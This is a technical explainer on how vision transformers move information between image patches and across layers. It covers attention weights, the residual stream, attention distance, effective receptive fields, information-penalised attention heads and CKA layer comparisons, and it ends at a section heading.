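# How vision transformers combine information across image patches and layers

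## How a vision transformer turns image patches into a class prediction

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network for images. It cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and updates those vectors over a stack of layers in which each vector can incorporate information from all the others. A final step uses the result to produce one output for the whole image, usually a class such as "goldfinch" or a summary vector that other software can use.

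Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, where its vectors stand for words or parts of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. Until then, convolutional networks had dominated image recognition. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small neighbourhood, so the network needs many layers to combine information from opposite corners of a photograph, while a vision transformer can do so in its first layer. This freedom means it needs more training data. After training on the 1.3 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, vision transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, and they outperformed them only with much larger training sets, of up to 303 million images.

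Vision transformers are also harder to explain than convolutional networks. In a convolutional network, the architecture alone shows which pixels could have influenced an early unit. A vision transformer's architecture rules out almost no pixels, so finding which parts of an image led to a prediction requires measuring what the trained network does.

### From pixels to tokens

ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, divides a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one per pixel and colour channel. The model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix $E$ to get a vector of 768 dimensions. The vector's size happens to match the patch's in this model, whereas ViT-Large maps the same 768 numbers to 1,024 dimensions. The resulting vector, called the patch token, represents its patch through the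 rest of the model and changes at every layer.

In front of the 196 patch tokens the model places a class token, written [CLS] in papers: an extra learned vector that starts out the same for every picture. To each of the 197 tokens it then adds a position embedding, another learned vector, one for each place in the sequence:

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{cls}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

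Here $x_1$ to $x_{196}$ are the flattened patches, and both $z_0$ and $E_{\text{pos}}$ have 197 rows and 768 columns. Without $E_{\text{pos}}$, shuffling the patches would leave the class token's output unchanged. Yet removing position embeddings lowers accuracy only slightly. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fitted a simple classifier on five ImageNet pictures per class and got 61.4% accuracy without the embeddings and 64.2% with them. More elaborate schemes, which encode row and column separately or the offset between two patches, gave 64.0%. The plain version already learns the layout of the grid from data, since the embeddings of neighbouring patches, and of patches in the same row or column, end up similar.

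### Inside a layer

ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, and each layer updates the tokens twice, first with attention and then with an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron):

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token vector on its own to a standard mean and spread. MSA is multi-head self-attention: 12 attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. Within a head, three learned matrices turn every normalised token $x_i$ into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each (768 divided by 12):

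$$q_i = x_iW_Q, \qquad k_i = x_iW_K, \qquad v_i = x_iW_V$$

The query of one token and the key of another give a score for the pair, and the value is what passes between them. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each receiving token $i$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{64})}$$

The head then collects the values in those proportions, and an output matrix $W_O$ brings the result back to 768 dimensions:

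$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_jW_O$$

The outputs of the 12 heads add up to the attention update for token $i$. The formula does not favour near patches over far ones, so training determines how far each head attends.

One head computes 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights, and the network's 144 heads compute about 5.6 million for a single photograph, so any picture of the model's "attention" shows a selection or an average of them. Because every token attends to every other, smaller patches take much more computation. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Base model processed 312 images per second on one graphics processor with patches of 16 pixels, but only 63 with patches of 8 pixels, which make 785 tokens.

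The MLP block takes one token at a time, widens it to 3,072 numbers, applies GELU (a smooth function that mutes negative inputs) and narrows it again:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \text{GELU}(xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The MLP block applies the same weights to each token separately. Layer normalisation also processes each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. Without attention, a patch token in the twelfth layer would depend only on its own 256 pixels and its place in the grid. Attention has about 2.4 million weights per layer, compared with 4.7 million in the MLP block, so roughly two thirds of a layer's weights process tokens separately.

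### The residual stream

Both update formulas end in a plus sign. No block replaces a token; it adds something to the vector that is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built a way of reading transformers on this fact. They call the running vector of a token its residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each block reads from the stream through a linear map and writes back by adding, and what one block has written stays until a later block cancels it. They worked this out on very small language models without MLP blocks, but the algebra carries over to images. Unrolled over the 12 layers, and with small constant terms left out, the final class token is a sum:

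$$z_{12}^{\text{cls}} = z_0^{\text{cls}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12}\text{head}_{\ell,h}(\text{cls}) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\text{MLP}_\ell(\text{cls})$$

That makes 157 terms: the starting vector, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Each head term splits further into one piece per source token, $A_{\text{cls},j}\,v_jW_O$. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used this split to trace an image summary back to layers, heads and patches.

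This sum has two limitations. A final layer normalisation divides the total by its spread, so each term's share depends a little on all the others. The terms are also not independent, because a head in layer 11 computes its output from the outputs of earlier layers. The sum shows only direct contributions, and Gandelsman and colleagues deliberately leave out the indirect ones.

Elhage and colleagues also observe that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which tokens a head takes information from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it takes and how it writes that information. Because these matrices are separate, two heads in a vision transformer can have identical attention maps but move entirely different information.

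### Why a large weight need not mean a large contribution

To illustrate the difference, suppose the class token, in one head, has only three patches to draw on, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the softmax weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose also that the vectors the patches pass on, after $W_O$, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with two dimensions instead of 768. The head then outputs (0.67, 0.15), and the first patch contributes the most, as its weight would suggest.

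Now make the third patch's vector ten times longer and leave the scores alone.

| Patch | Score | Attention weight | Vector passed on | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.24) | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, −10) | (0, −0.90) | 0.90 |

The output becomes (0.67, −0.66). The patch with 9% of the attention now makes the largest contribution and reverses the sign of the second coordinate. A heat map of the attention weights would look the same as before, with patch 1 bright and patch 3 nearly black.

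Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the opposite in BERT, a language model from Google. Earlier researchers had been puzzled that BERT's heads give large weights to a separator token that carries no meaning, especially since changing those weights barely affected the predictions. When Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight, most of the separator's apparent contribution vanished, because heads that gave it a large weight tended to draw a short vector from it (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero, at −0.06. The weights therefore systematically overstated the contribution of a few special tokens, while for other tokens the differences in vector length only made the weights less precise.

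A long contribution does not necessarily affect a class score. If a classifier scores "goldfinch" by the first coordinate alone, patch 3's long contribution neither raises nor lowers that score. A patch token with a long vector in the residual stream also does not necessarily pass on a long vector, because layer normalisation removes its length before $W_V$ applies, leaving the result to depend on the token's direction relative to that matrix.

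### Class token or average

After the last layer, the model has to turn 197 vectors into one prediction. The original design uses only the class token's final vector, which it normalises and multiplies by a matrix with one column per class. This gives each class a score, called a logit. The model predicts the class with the highest logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

The class token starts out identical for every photograph, so any information it holds about a particular photograph came in through attention. Layer 12's changes to the patch tokens cannot affect the prediction, because attention in that layer uses the patch tokens from layer 11 and nothing uses the final ones.

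Global average pooling does without a class token and averages the final patch tokens:

$$\text{logits} = \Big(\frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196} z_{12}^{\,i}\Big)W_{\text{head}}$$

Because the last step is linear, the logit of a class equals the average of the logits that each patch token would give on its own (normalisation and constants aside). This readout works even in a network without attention, where a class token would receive no information from the patches. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, trained such a network, a very small ViT with its attention blocks removed, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for the same network with attention. For this small model and easy set of classes, letting patches exchange information therefore added nine percentage points to the accuracy achieved by pooling local evidence.

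Dosovitskiy and colleagues' first attempt at average pooling performed badly, but they later traced the whole difference to the learning rate. With a suitable learning rate, average pooling works about as well as the class token. According to *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025), CeiT and T2T-ViT kept the class token, while the Swin Transformer and CPVT use average pooling, and CPVT gained accuracy by switching. Some newer models also carry register tokens, which are extra tokens with no image content. For someone studying the network's internals, the choice of readout matters more than one would expect from the accuracy figures, because training directly shapes whatever the readout uses. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) trained models with each readout and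 found that their final patch tokens held different information.

### Three kinds of training

Within the limits set by the architecture, which information moves through a vision transformer depends on its weights, and therefore on how it was trained. Three kinds of training recur in research on these models.

Supervised training uses labeled images to adjust all the weights so that the correct class has the highest logit. Accuracy depends on the amount of training data. The ViT-B/16 of Dosovitskiy and colleagues reached 77.9% on ImageNet when trained on ImageNet alone, and 84.2% when first trained on the 303 million images.

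CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learns from captions. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that matching pairs get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. To classify a photograph, CLIP encodes a sentence such as "An image of a goldfinch" for each class and picks the sentence whose vector is closest to the image's. These sentence vectors replace the output matrix, and the model needs no training on the classes themselves.

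DINO, from Facebook's research group, trains without labels or captions. Caron and colleagues show different crops of one picture to two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and train the student to reproduce the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Only the student receives the small crops, so it has to use a fragment of the picture to match what the teacher computed from most of it. DINO's class token is therefore not tied to any class, and classification requires training a linear layer on top of the frozen network (78.2% on ImageNet for ViT-B/16). *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) lists DINO's successor, DINOv3, at up to 7 billion parameters and 1.7 billion training images. DINOv3 also replaces the learned position embeddings with rotary ones, which include position in the comparison of queries and keys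 instead of adding it to the tokens at the start (*What DINO saw*, 2026).

### Five questions about the same network

Researchers use three basic tools to study the inside of these models. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen internal vectors to test what information they contain. An ablation removes an internal activation, or replaces it with zeros or its average over many images, to see how the output changes. Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another. For example, researchers can copy an activation from a run on a cat photograph into a run on a dog photograph and check whether the prediction shifts toward "cat".

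Researchers can use these tools and the attention weights to investigate five questions, but they can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The attention weights determine where a token attends. In the example with three patches, the class token attends mostly to patch 1.

The amount of information that moves depends on how much the transmitted vector varies with the image. If patch 1 passed on the same vector for every image, that vector would carry no information about the patch's content, even though the head gave the patch two thirds of its weight.

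Probes and token decoding both test what information can be decoded from a token. Token decoding does this by applying the model's own output head to a single patch token. But a token can contain information that no later layer uses. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) proves that a toy transformer with a fixed architecture can classify optimally in several ways, which differ in what the patch tokens decode to. The paper also finds that some real models produce inverted decoded maps.

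One can measure what a component adds to the output by taking its term in the residual sum and computing how much that term raises or lowers a logit. This is nearly pure arithmetic, but it misses all indirect effects. For example, a head in layer 3 may add nothing to the goldfinch logit and still supply information that a head in layer 11 depends on.

Establishing what the output depends on requires an intervention, and the result varies with the kind of intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying an activation from a corrupted run into a clean one tests whether the original activation was necessary, while copying from clean to corrupted tests whether it was sufficient to restore the behaviour. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, and a researcher who only corrupts them one at a time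 will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Such redundancy occurs in language models, where Heimersheim and Nanda report that other components compensated for about 70% of the effect when experimenters knocked one out.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies another limitation of testing one site at a time, for idealised networks whose parts interact through polynomials of up to third degree. When the connection between the patched sites is linear up to a constant, single-site patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of this family of networks with two sites, and 71.4% with five.

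## How far attention reaches and how much information it carries

Attention weights are easy to record, so researchers first studied the exchange between patches by measuring how far across the image those weights reach. The usual summary is mean attention distance: the distance in pixels between a query patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. For one head and one image with $N$ patches it is

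$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert$$

where $p_i$ is the position of patch $i$. Researchers then average $d$ over many images. Suppose a patch gives 70% of its attention to itself, 20% to its right-hand neighbour and 10% to a patch ten columns away. With patches of 16 pixels, its distance is 0.2 × 16 + 0.1 × 160 = 19.2 pixels, and five sixths of that comes from the one distant patch.

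On the 14 × 14 grid of ViT-B/16, a head that weighted every patch equally would have a mean attention distance of about 7.3 patches, or 117 pixels, slightly more than half the width of the image. A head with a mean distance near 117 pixels may therefore be attending selectively to distant patches or averaging over the whole image.

Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Growing to See*, separate these cases with two more quantities computed from the same weights. The entropy of a patch's attention, divided by $\log N$, is 0 when a single patch receives all of it and 1 when it is uniform. The other quantity, query–key normalised mutual information (NMI), compares the attention of different query patches:

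$$\text{NMI} = \frac{\mathcal{H}(\bar{A}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathcal{H}(A_i)}{\sqrt{\log N \cdot \mathcal{H}(\bar{A})}}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy before that division, $A_i$ is the attention pattern of patch $i$, and $\bar{A}$ is the average pattern over all patches. NMI is 0 when every patch has the same pattern and 1 when each patch attends to a different single patch. Four artificial heads on the 14 × 14 grid show that distance alone reveals little.

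| Each patch attends to | Mean distance in patches | In pixels | Entropy | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All patches equally | 7.3 | 117 | 1 | 0 |
| The top left corner patch | 10.1 | 161 | 0 | 0 |
| The patch opposite it, mirrored through the centre | 10.7 | 171 | 0 | 1 |

The last two heads have almost the same attention distance, but in one, all 196 patches receive an identical vector from the corner, while in the other, each patch receives a vector from a different place. Even NMI measures only how strongly a patch's location determines where it attends, not what information the attended patches pass on.

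Researchers also differ in how they treat the class token, which has no position in the image, when they calculate attention distance. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues drop it and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. Roy Gosthipaty and Paul (2022), in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, a tutorial with code, drop it without rescaling. As a result, a head that gave half its attention to the class token and spread the rest evenly would have an attention distance of 58 pixels instead of 117 and look fairly local. Roy Gosthipaty and Paul credit the code to Simon Kornblith, who also worked on the best-known distance measurements, so those may also omit the rescaling.

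### Local and global heads in the same layer

Those measurements come from Raghu and colleagues, who compared vision transformers of several sizes, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, with convolutional networks called ResNets. They trained most of the models on JFT-300M, Google's collection of about 300 million labelled images, and computed attention distances over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In each of the two lowest layers, some heads attended to nearby patches while others attended across the whole image. In the two highest layers, every head attended globally.

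A convolutional network has nothing like the global heads in its early layers, and the difference shows in the features. Raghu and colleagues took subsets of heads from the transformer's first layer, ordered from most local to most global, and compared their outputs with those of a ResNet's lower layers, using a similarity score for sets of vectors. Similarity fell steadily as the subset's mean attention distance grew, so for these heads, distance is related to the content of their outputs.

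The pattern depended on the amount of training data. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 on ImageNet alone, the models did not develop local heads in their lowest layers, and both were much less accurate than when trained on the larger dataset. The smaller ViT-B/32 developed local heads on either dataset and performed about equally well on both. Raghu and colleagues suggest that attending locally in early layers, which convolution enforces, matters for good performance. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across three models. Too little data could have reduced accuracy and prevented local heads for separate reasons, and the experiment did not test whether forcing the large models to attend locally would restore their accuracy.

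Over 1,000 photographs, Roy Gosthipaty and Paul found longer attention distances in a ViT-B/16 first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k than in one trained on the usual ImageNet. More data went with more global attention in their comparison, whereas Raghu and colleagues found that it went with more local heads. Both findings can hold, since Raghu and colleagues' finding concerns the lowest layers of very large models, and Roy Gosthipaty and Paul's concerns the overall spread in a medium-sized one. Together, they show that more data does not always make attention more local. A ViT-B/16 trained to imitate a convolutional network had shorter attention distances than one trained without such a teacher.

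### Training decides where the local layers are

In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2023) compared six methods of training the same architecture, ViT-B/16. The methods were supervised learning, CLIP, DINO, MoCo, MAE and BEiT. DINO and MoCo learn by matching different views of the same image, while MAE and BEiT learn by predicting hidden parts of each image. The researchers measured every attention head in all 12 layers on 5,000 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes.

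In all six models, attention was fairly global in the first layers and became more local around layers 3 to 6. In the supervised network, CLIP, DINO and MoCo, attention distances then rose again until the last layers contained only global heads. In MAE and BEiT, the average distance stayed lower, and the last layers still contained both local and global heads. Walmer and colleagues attribute the variety of attention maps in the late layers of MAE and BEiT to the training task, because a network that must reconstruct every region cannot concentrate on the main object.

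The dip around layers 3 to 6 contradicts a simple progression from mixed to global layers. Raghu and colleagues plotted only the two lowest and two highest layers, so their plots would not show it.

The contrast between the two kinds of self-supervised training has held up in other studies. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, found consistent attention distances and NMI within each family, across several methods and model sizes. They also warn that layer averages can mislead. In the third layer of MoCo, a single head with an NMI close to 1 raised the average to the level of SimMIM, a reconstruction model, although most of MoCo's heads behaved differently. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) shows mathematically that, under a simplified model of image data, masked reconstruction leads to diverse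 attention patterns, while contrastive training, which pulls matching views together, makes attention collapse to global patterns.

Attention distance also doesn't show direction. A head that always attends to the patch directly above and a head that averages over the four nearest neighbours both have an attention distance of 16 pixels, but only the first can help detect that one feature sits on top of another. To see the shape of local attention, Walmer and colleagues shifted each patch's attention map to put the patch at the centre, then averaged the shifted maps over all patches and images. Some heads attended to a soft neighbourhood around the patch, some along its row or column, and some to a spot at a fixed offset, such as just above it. Walmer and colleagues found these offset heads in all six models and conclude that vision transformers need them. Finding them in every model is good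 evidence that they are useful, but showing that they are necessary would require removing them.

A long attention distance can also be misleading because it doesn't always mean that a head is comparing distant parts of the picture. In the middle and late layers of the supervised network and CLIP, attention fell on sparse patterns that repeated across heads and layers and had no apparent relation to the scene. Those heads resemble the corner head in the table more than the mirrored one.

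Measurements on more recent models confirm that late layers tend to be global, but other patterns vary. *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that attention distance in CLIP's ViT-L/14 rises with depth, from local layers through mixed ones to global ones. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained 24-layer ViT-L/16 networks on ImageNet using the DINOv3 recipe and measured them on 12,419 validation images. In their ordinary network, attention was most local around layer 11, where it also depended most on the position of the query patch. Layer 11 is within the range that Walmer and colleagues found, relative to network depth.

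They then changed only how the network reached its full depth, starting with four layers and repeatedly inserting copies of existing ones instead of training all 24 from the beginning. The finished network had the same architecture, training images and objective, but its attention was most local around layers 3 to 6. A linear classifier on its frozen features scored about 83.7% on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for the ordinary network. In MAE, the same procedure made attention widen and narrow every four layers, a cycle that was still recognisable after ten times as much training. Two networks can therefore perform almost equally well while alternating between local and global attention in different orders, so it would be risky to infer a trained network's attention profile from its architecture or even its training objective.

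### Effective receptive fields

Attention distance describes one head in one layer. The patches it attends to have already exchanged information in earlier layers, so a head that reaches only its neighbours can still bring in information from the far side of the image. The effective receptive field accounts for this accumulation. It measures how strongly a small change to each input pixel $x_p$ would change a token at layer $\ell$, usually the one at the centre of the image:

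$$R_\ell(p) = \text{average over images and channels } c \text{ of } \left|\frac{\partial z_{\ell,c}^{\text{centre}}}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

Raghu and colleagues computed these maps over 32 photographs. The receptive field was small in the ResNets and grew gradually. It was larger from the start in the vision transformers and became much more global about halfway through the network, though the centre token depended most strongly on its own patch throughout.

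An attention head in a later layer can gather information from the entire image while the token it updates remains mostly about one place. Raghu and colleagues compared the attention output before and after its addition to the residual stream. In later layers, the patch's own pixels dominated the token's receptive field only after the addition, because the stream still carried what the token already held.

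Training causes receptive fields to grow from layer to layer. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) trained vision transformers on retinal waves, the patterns of activity that occur in an animal's retina before it can see. Receptive fields grew across the layers of the trained networks but hardly at all in untrained ones, even though every layer in both can attend to the whole image.

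Receptive fields are difficult to compare across papers because the methods differ. *VisionHOPE* (2026) averages over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at 512 × 512 pixels, takes the four central features together, and keeps only positive activations and positive gradients. The resulting map for DeiT-S, a small supervised vision transformer, is still concentrated around the centre at the second block. This is compatible with the global heads that Raghu and colleagues saw in early layers, because the residual stream keeps a token's own patch prominent. Gradients also describe only the effect of very small changes to the pixels, so replacing a distant patch altogether could have a larger effect than its gradient suggests.

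### Why distant patches can dominate at high resolution

Much recent work uses images far larger than 224 pixels, which shifts the balance between near and far attention. In *MEROS*, Yu, Xue and colleagues (2026) examined a Base-size DINOv3 model on five photographs at 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, each a grid of 128 × 128 patches. They divided the grid into tiles of 16 × 16 patches and measured how much of a patch's attention stayed within its own tile.

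A patch inside the tile typically received 4 to 13 times as much weight as one outside, but there were 63 times as many patches outside, so together they received most of the attention. Their median share was 72% to 80% in a middle layer and 84% to 90% in the last. Under uniform attention it would be 98.4%, so these heads favoured nearby patches, but most of what they averaged still came from far away. The class token and the registers received 3% to 6% of the attention in the middle layer and at most 0.5% in the last, so forgetting to rescale the weights after dropping these tokens would hardly change the distances in this model.

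Yu and colleagues limited which tokens each patch could attend to in order to reduce computation, and their experiments also test the effect of removing distant attention. In one version, each patch attended only to its own tile, the nearest patches around the tile, the class token and the registers, about a seventh of all tokens in total. On two segmentation benchmarks, with DINOv3 and MAE models, this lowered mean intersection over union (which runs from 0 to 100) by 11.3 points on average. Another version used the same number of tokens but replaced the patches around the tile with a random eighth of all patches outside it, each counted eight times, and the loss fell to 0.5 points.

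The networks therefore needed distant patches, but it hardly mattered which ones they used. This fits averaging broadly over the scene better than precisely comparing two distant objects. There are limits to how far this generalizes, because the attention distribution comes from five photographs and two layers, and the scores are for labelling pixels, not classifying whole images. At 224 pixels, a single tile would also cover the entire grid.

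### Putting a price on information

An attention head that averages over many patches can carry a lot of information about the image or almost none, and neither its attention distance nor the entropy of its weights can show which. Murphy measured the amount directly by training vision transformers with a penalty on the information each attention head writes. The networks are ViT-Tiny, the smallest standard size, with 12 layers of three heads each, and Murphy placed a noisy bottleneck after each of the 36 heads.

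For each patch, the head computes an update $\Delta$ in the usual way. A small encoder network converts $\Delta$ into a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each dimension of a new vector $z$, and the model draws $z$ from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. A decoder network then converts $z$ back into an update, which the output matrix writes to the residual stream. The attention weights and the MLP blocks work as usual.

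The noise matters because, without it, an encoder could pack unlimited detail into the decimals of a single number. With noise, two messages are distinguishable only if their distributions differ. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss plus a charge for information:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \beta \sum_{\text{heads, patches}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \Delta)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

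Here $q(z \mid \Delta)$ is the distribution the encoder outputs for this update, and $p(z)$ is a standard normal distribution, the same for every patch and image. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $q$ departs from $p$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. For one dimension with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$ nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the encoder outputs $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every update, the divergence is zero and $z$ is pure noise. To send any information, the encoder must move the mean or narrow the spread, and either change increases the divergence.

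The charge is also an upper limit on the information sent. Averaged over all updates, it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Delta\big[D_{\text{KL}}(q(z \mid \Delta)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(\Delta; z) + D_{\text{KL}}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)) \;\geq\; I(\Delta; z)$$

The average KL divergence of a message from the standard normal has two parts. The mutual information $I(\Delta; z)$ is how much $z$ reveals about the update. The other part is the divergence of the overall distribution of messages, $q(z)$, from the standard normal. This part cannot be negative, so the average divergence is an upper limit on the mutual information, but the limit can be loose. For example, if an encoder uses $\mu = 2$ for half of the patches and $\mu = -2$ for the other half, with $\sigma = 1$, the divergence is 2 nats per message, but a choice between two equally likely options can carry at most 0.69 nats.

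Another reason the figures may overstate the exchange between patches is that a head's update usually includes a contribution from the receiving patch itself. Some of the information counted can therefore be information that the patch already had.

### How much accuracy a little communication buys

Murphy trained networks at many values of $\beta$ on the 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their accuracies range between that of the network without attention, 69.2%, and that of the ordinary ViT, 78.2%. About one nat for every ten patches, or some 20 nats for a whole image, raised accuracy by one to two percentage points. About one nat per patch raised it by roughly two more. Over much of the range, accuracy grew in proportion to the logarithm of the information, so each gain of the same size required several times as much information as the last. With no penalty on information ($\beta = 0$), the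 networks were still about one point below the ordinary ViT, which suggests that the bottlenecks themselves slightly reduce accuracy.

Because these networks use global average pooling, Murphy could identify the top class for each patch and calculate the effective number of top classes in an image as $1/\sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the share of patches whose top class is $c$. If the top class is "goldfinch" for half the patches and "canary" for the other half, the result is 2.

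Without attention, the effective number of classes in a single image often exceeded 50, and the logits of different patches lay 100 or more apart. The average over patches was still right for more than two thirds of the images, because many errors cancelled out. As the penalty on information was reduced, the patches gradually agreed more and their logits moved closer together. For most images, the final class probabilities were similar across the whole range of networks, so attention substantially changed the prediction for only a minority.

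A high $\beta$ also switched most heads off. Murphy counted a head as active if its information penalty exceeded 0.01 nats for at least one patch in the validation set. All 36 heads were active at $\beta = 0.01$, 14 at $\beta = 1$, 4 at $\beta = 4$, and only 1 at $\beta = 10$. The remaining head was in the final layer, and for 99% of patches the penalty on its message was less than half a nat. It used a single dimension of $z$, so its message amounted to one positive or negative number.

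Patches with strongly negative values tended to belong to repeated patterns. To test whether the head responds to repetition, Murphy took 1,024 images, chose a random patch in each, and pasted copies of it at 4, 16 or 64 random places in the same image. With more copies, the message for the original patch moved further in the negative direction, and the head's attention map showed high values at the pasted locations. Sixty-four copies overwrite a third of the image, so the shift could in principle be a response to general damage. But one of the active heads in the $\beta = 4$ network showed no such trend under the same treatment, which makes that explanation unlikely. Networks trained from two other random starting points also developed a single head that seems to respond to repetition.

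This head finds matching patches anywhere in the image, but it writes less than one bit of information to most patches.

It is unclear how much of this applies to an ordinary image classifier, because the networks are tiny and distinguishing 100 classes may require less context than distinguishing the usual 1,000. The networks also use average pooling. In a network that classifies from a class token instead, a message that patches receive in the final layer cannot influence the prediction, so the same repetition signal would have to arrive earlier or take another form.

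A more basic limitation is that the network was trained under the penalty, though Murphy chose this deliberately. Adding noise to a finished network would disturb it in ways that never occurred during training, so its behaviour under the noise might not reflect its normal operation. Training with the noise avoids that problem but produces a different network, one penalised for the information it communicates. The measured amounts of information therefore show how little communication can suffice for a given accuracy, and an unrestricted ViT may send far more than is necessary.

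The networks that transmit less information also don't simply contain the first few heads of those that transmit more. Murphy compared the messages of different heads by how similarly they sorted the patches of the validation set. The repetition signal reappeared in weaker form at $\beta = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, but otherwise few of the 14 heads at $\beta = 1$ closely matched any of the four at $\beta = 4$.

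## How information builds up over the layers and reaches the class token

Attention distance and the amount of information a head writes both describe a single layer. Following an image through the whole network requires comparing the information in the tokens at different layers and finding out when the class token collects information from the patches.

### Comparing layers with CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers by the relations between images in each, because neuron 5 in one layer need not correspond to neuron 5 in another, and layers of different networks may have different numbers of neurons. If a goldfinch and a canary have similar vectors in one layer while a truck has a very different one, CKA measures whether the same holds in the other layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA for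 comparing neural networks, and Raghu and colleagues used it to compare first-layer attention heads with a ResNet.

Let $X$ hold one layer's activations for $n$ images, with a row per image and a column per neuron, and let $Y$ hold the other layer's activations for the same images. After subtracting the mean from every column, the linear version of CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

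where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of neurons. It equals, however, a sum over pairs of images, in which each pair contributes its dot product in one layer times its dot product in the other. It is therefore large when the same pairs of images are similar in both layers. The denominator brings the score into the range from 0 to 1.

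Rotating all the vectors of a layer, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them along one direction changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity to stretching because they proved that a score unaffected by any invertible linear transformation gives the same value for all layers whose activations span as many dimensions as there are images, so it cannot tell wide layers apart. In their tests, CKA matched the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points, while earlier scores failed to do so.

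However, a few directions can dominate CKA, because distances between images depend mostly on the directions in which the vectors vary most. Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 100, and each layer has 99 other directions, each with a variance of 1, that are unrelated to those in the other layer. CKA is then $100^2/(100^2 + 99) = 0.99$, although the layers differ in 99 of their 100 directions, which account for about half of the total variance.

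A few extreme images can do the same. With one neuron per layer, CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons. If both neurons have mean 0 and variance 1 over 99 images and are uncorrelated, adding one image with a value of 20 in both layers raises CKA from 0 to 0.64. A high score therefore shows that two layers are similar in whatever varies most across the images. The small difference that separates a goldfinch from a canary could appear or vanish between the layers with little change in the score.

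### Even similarity and skip connections

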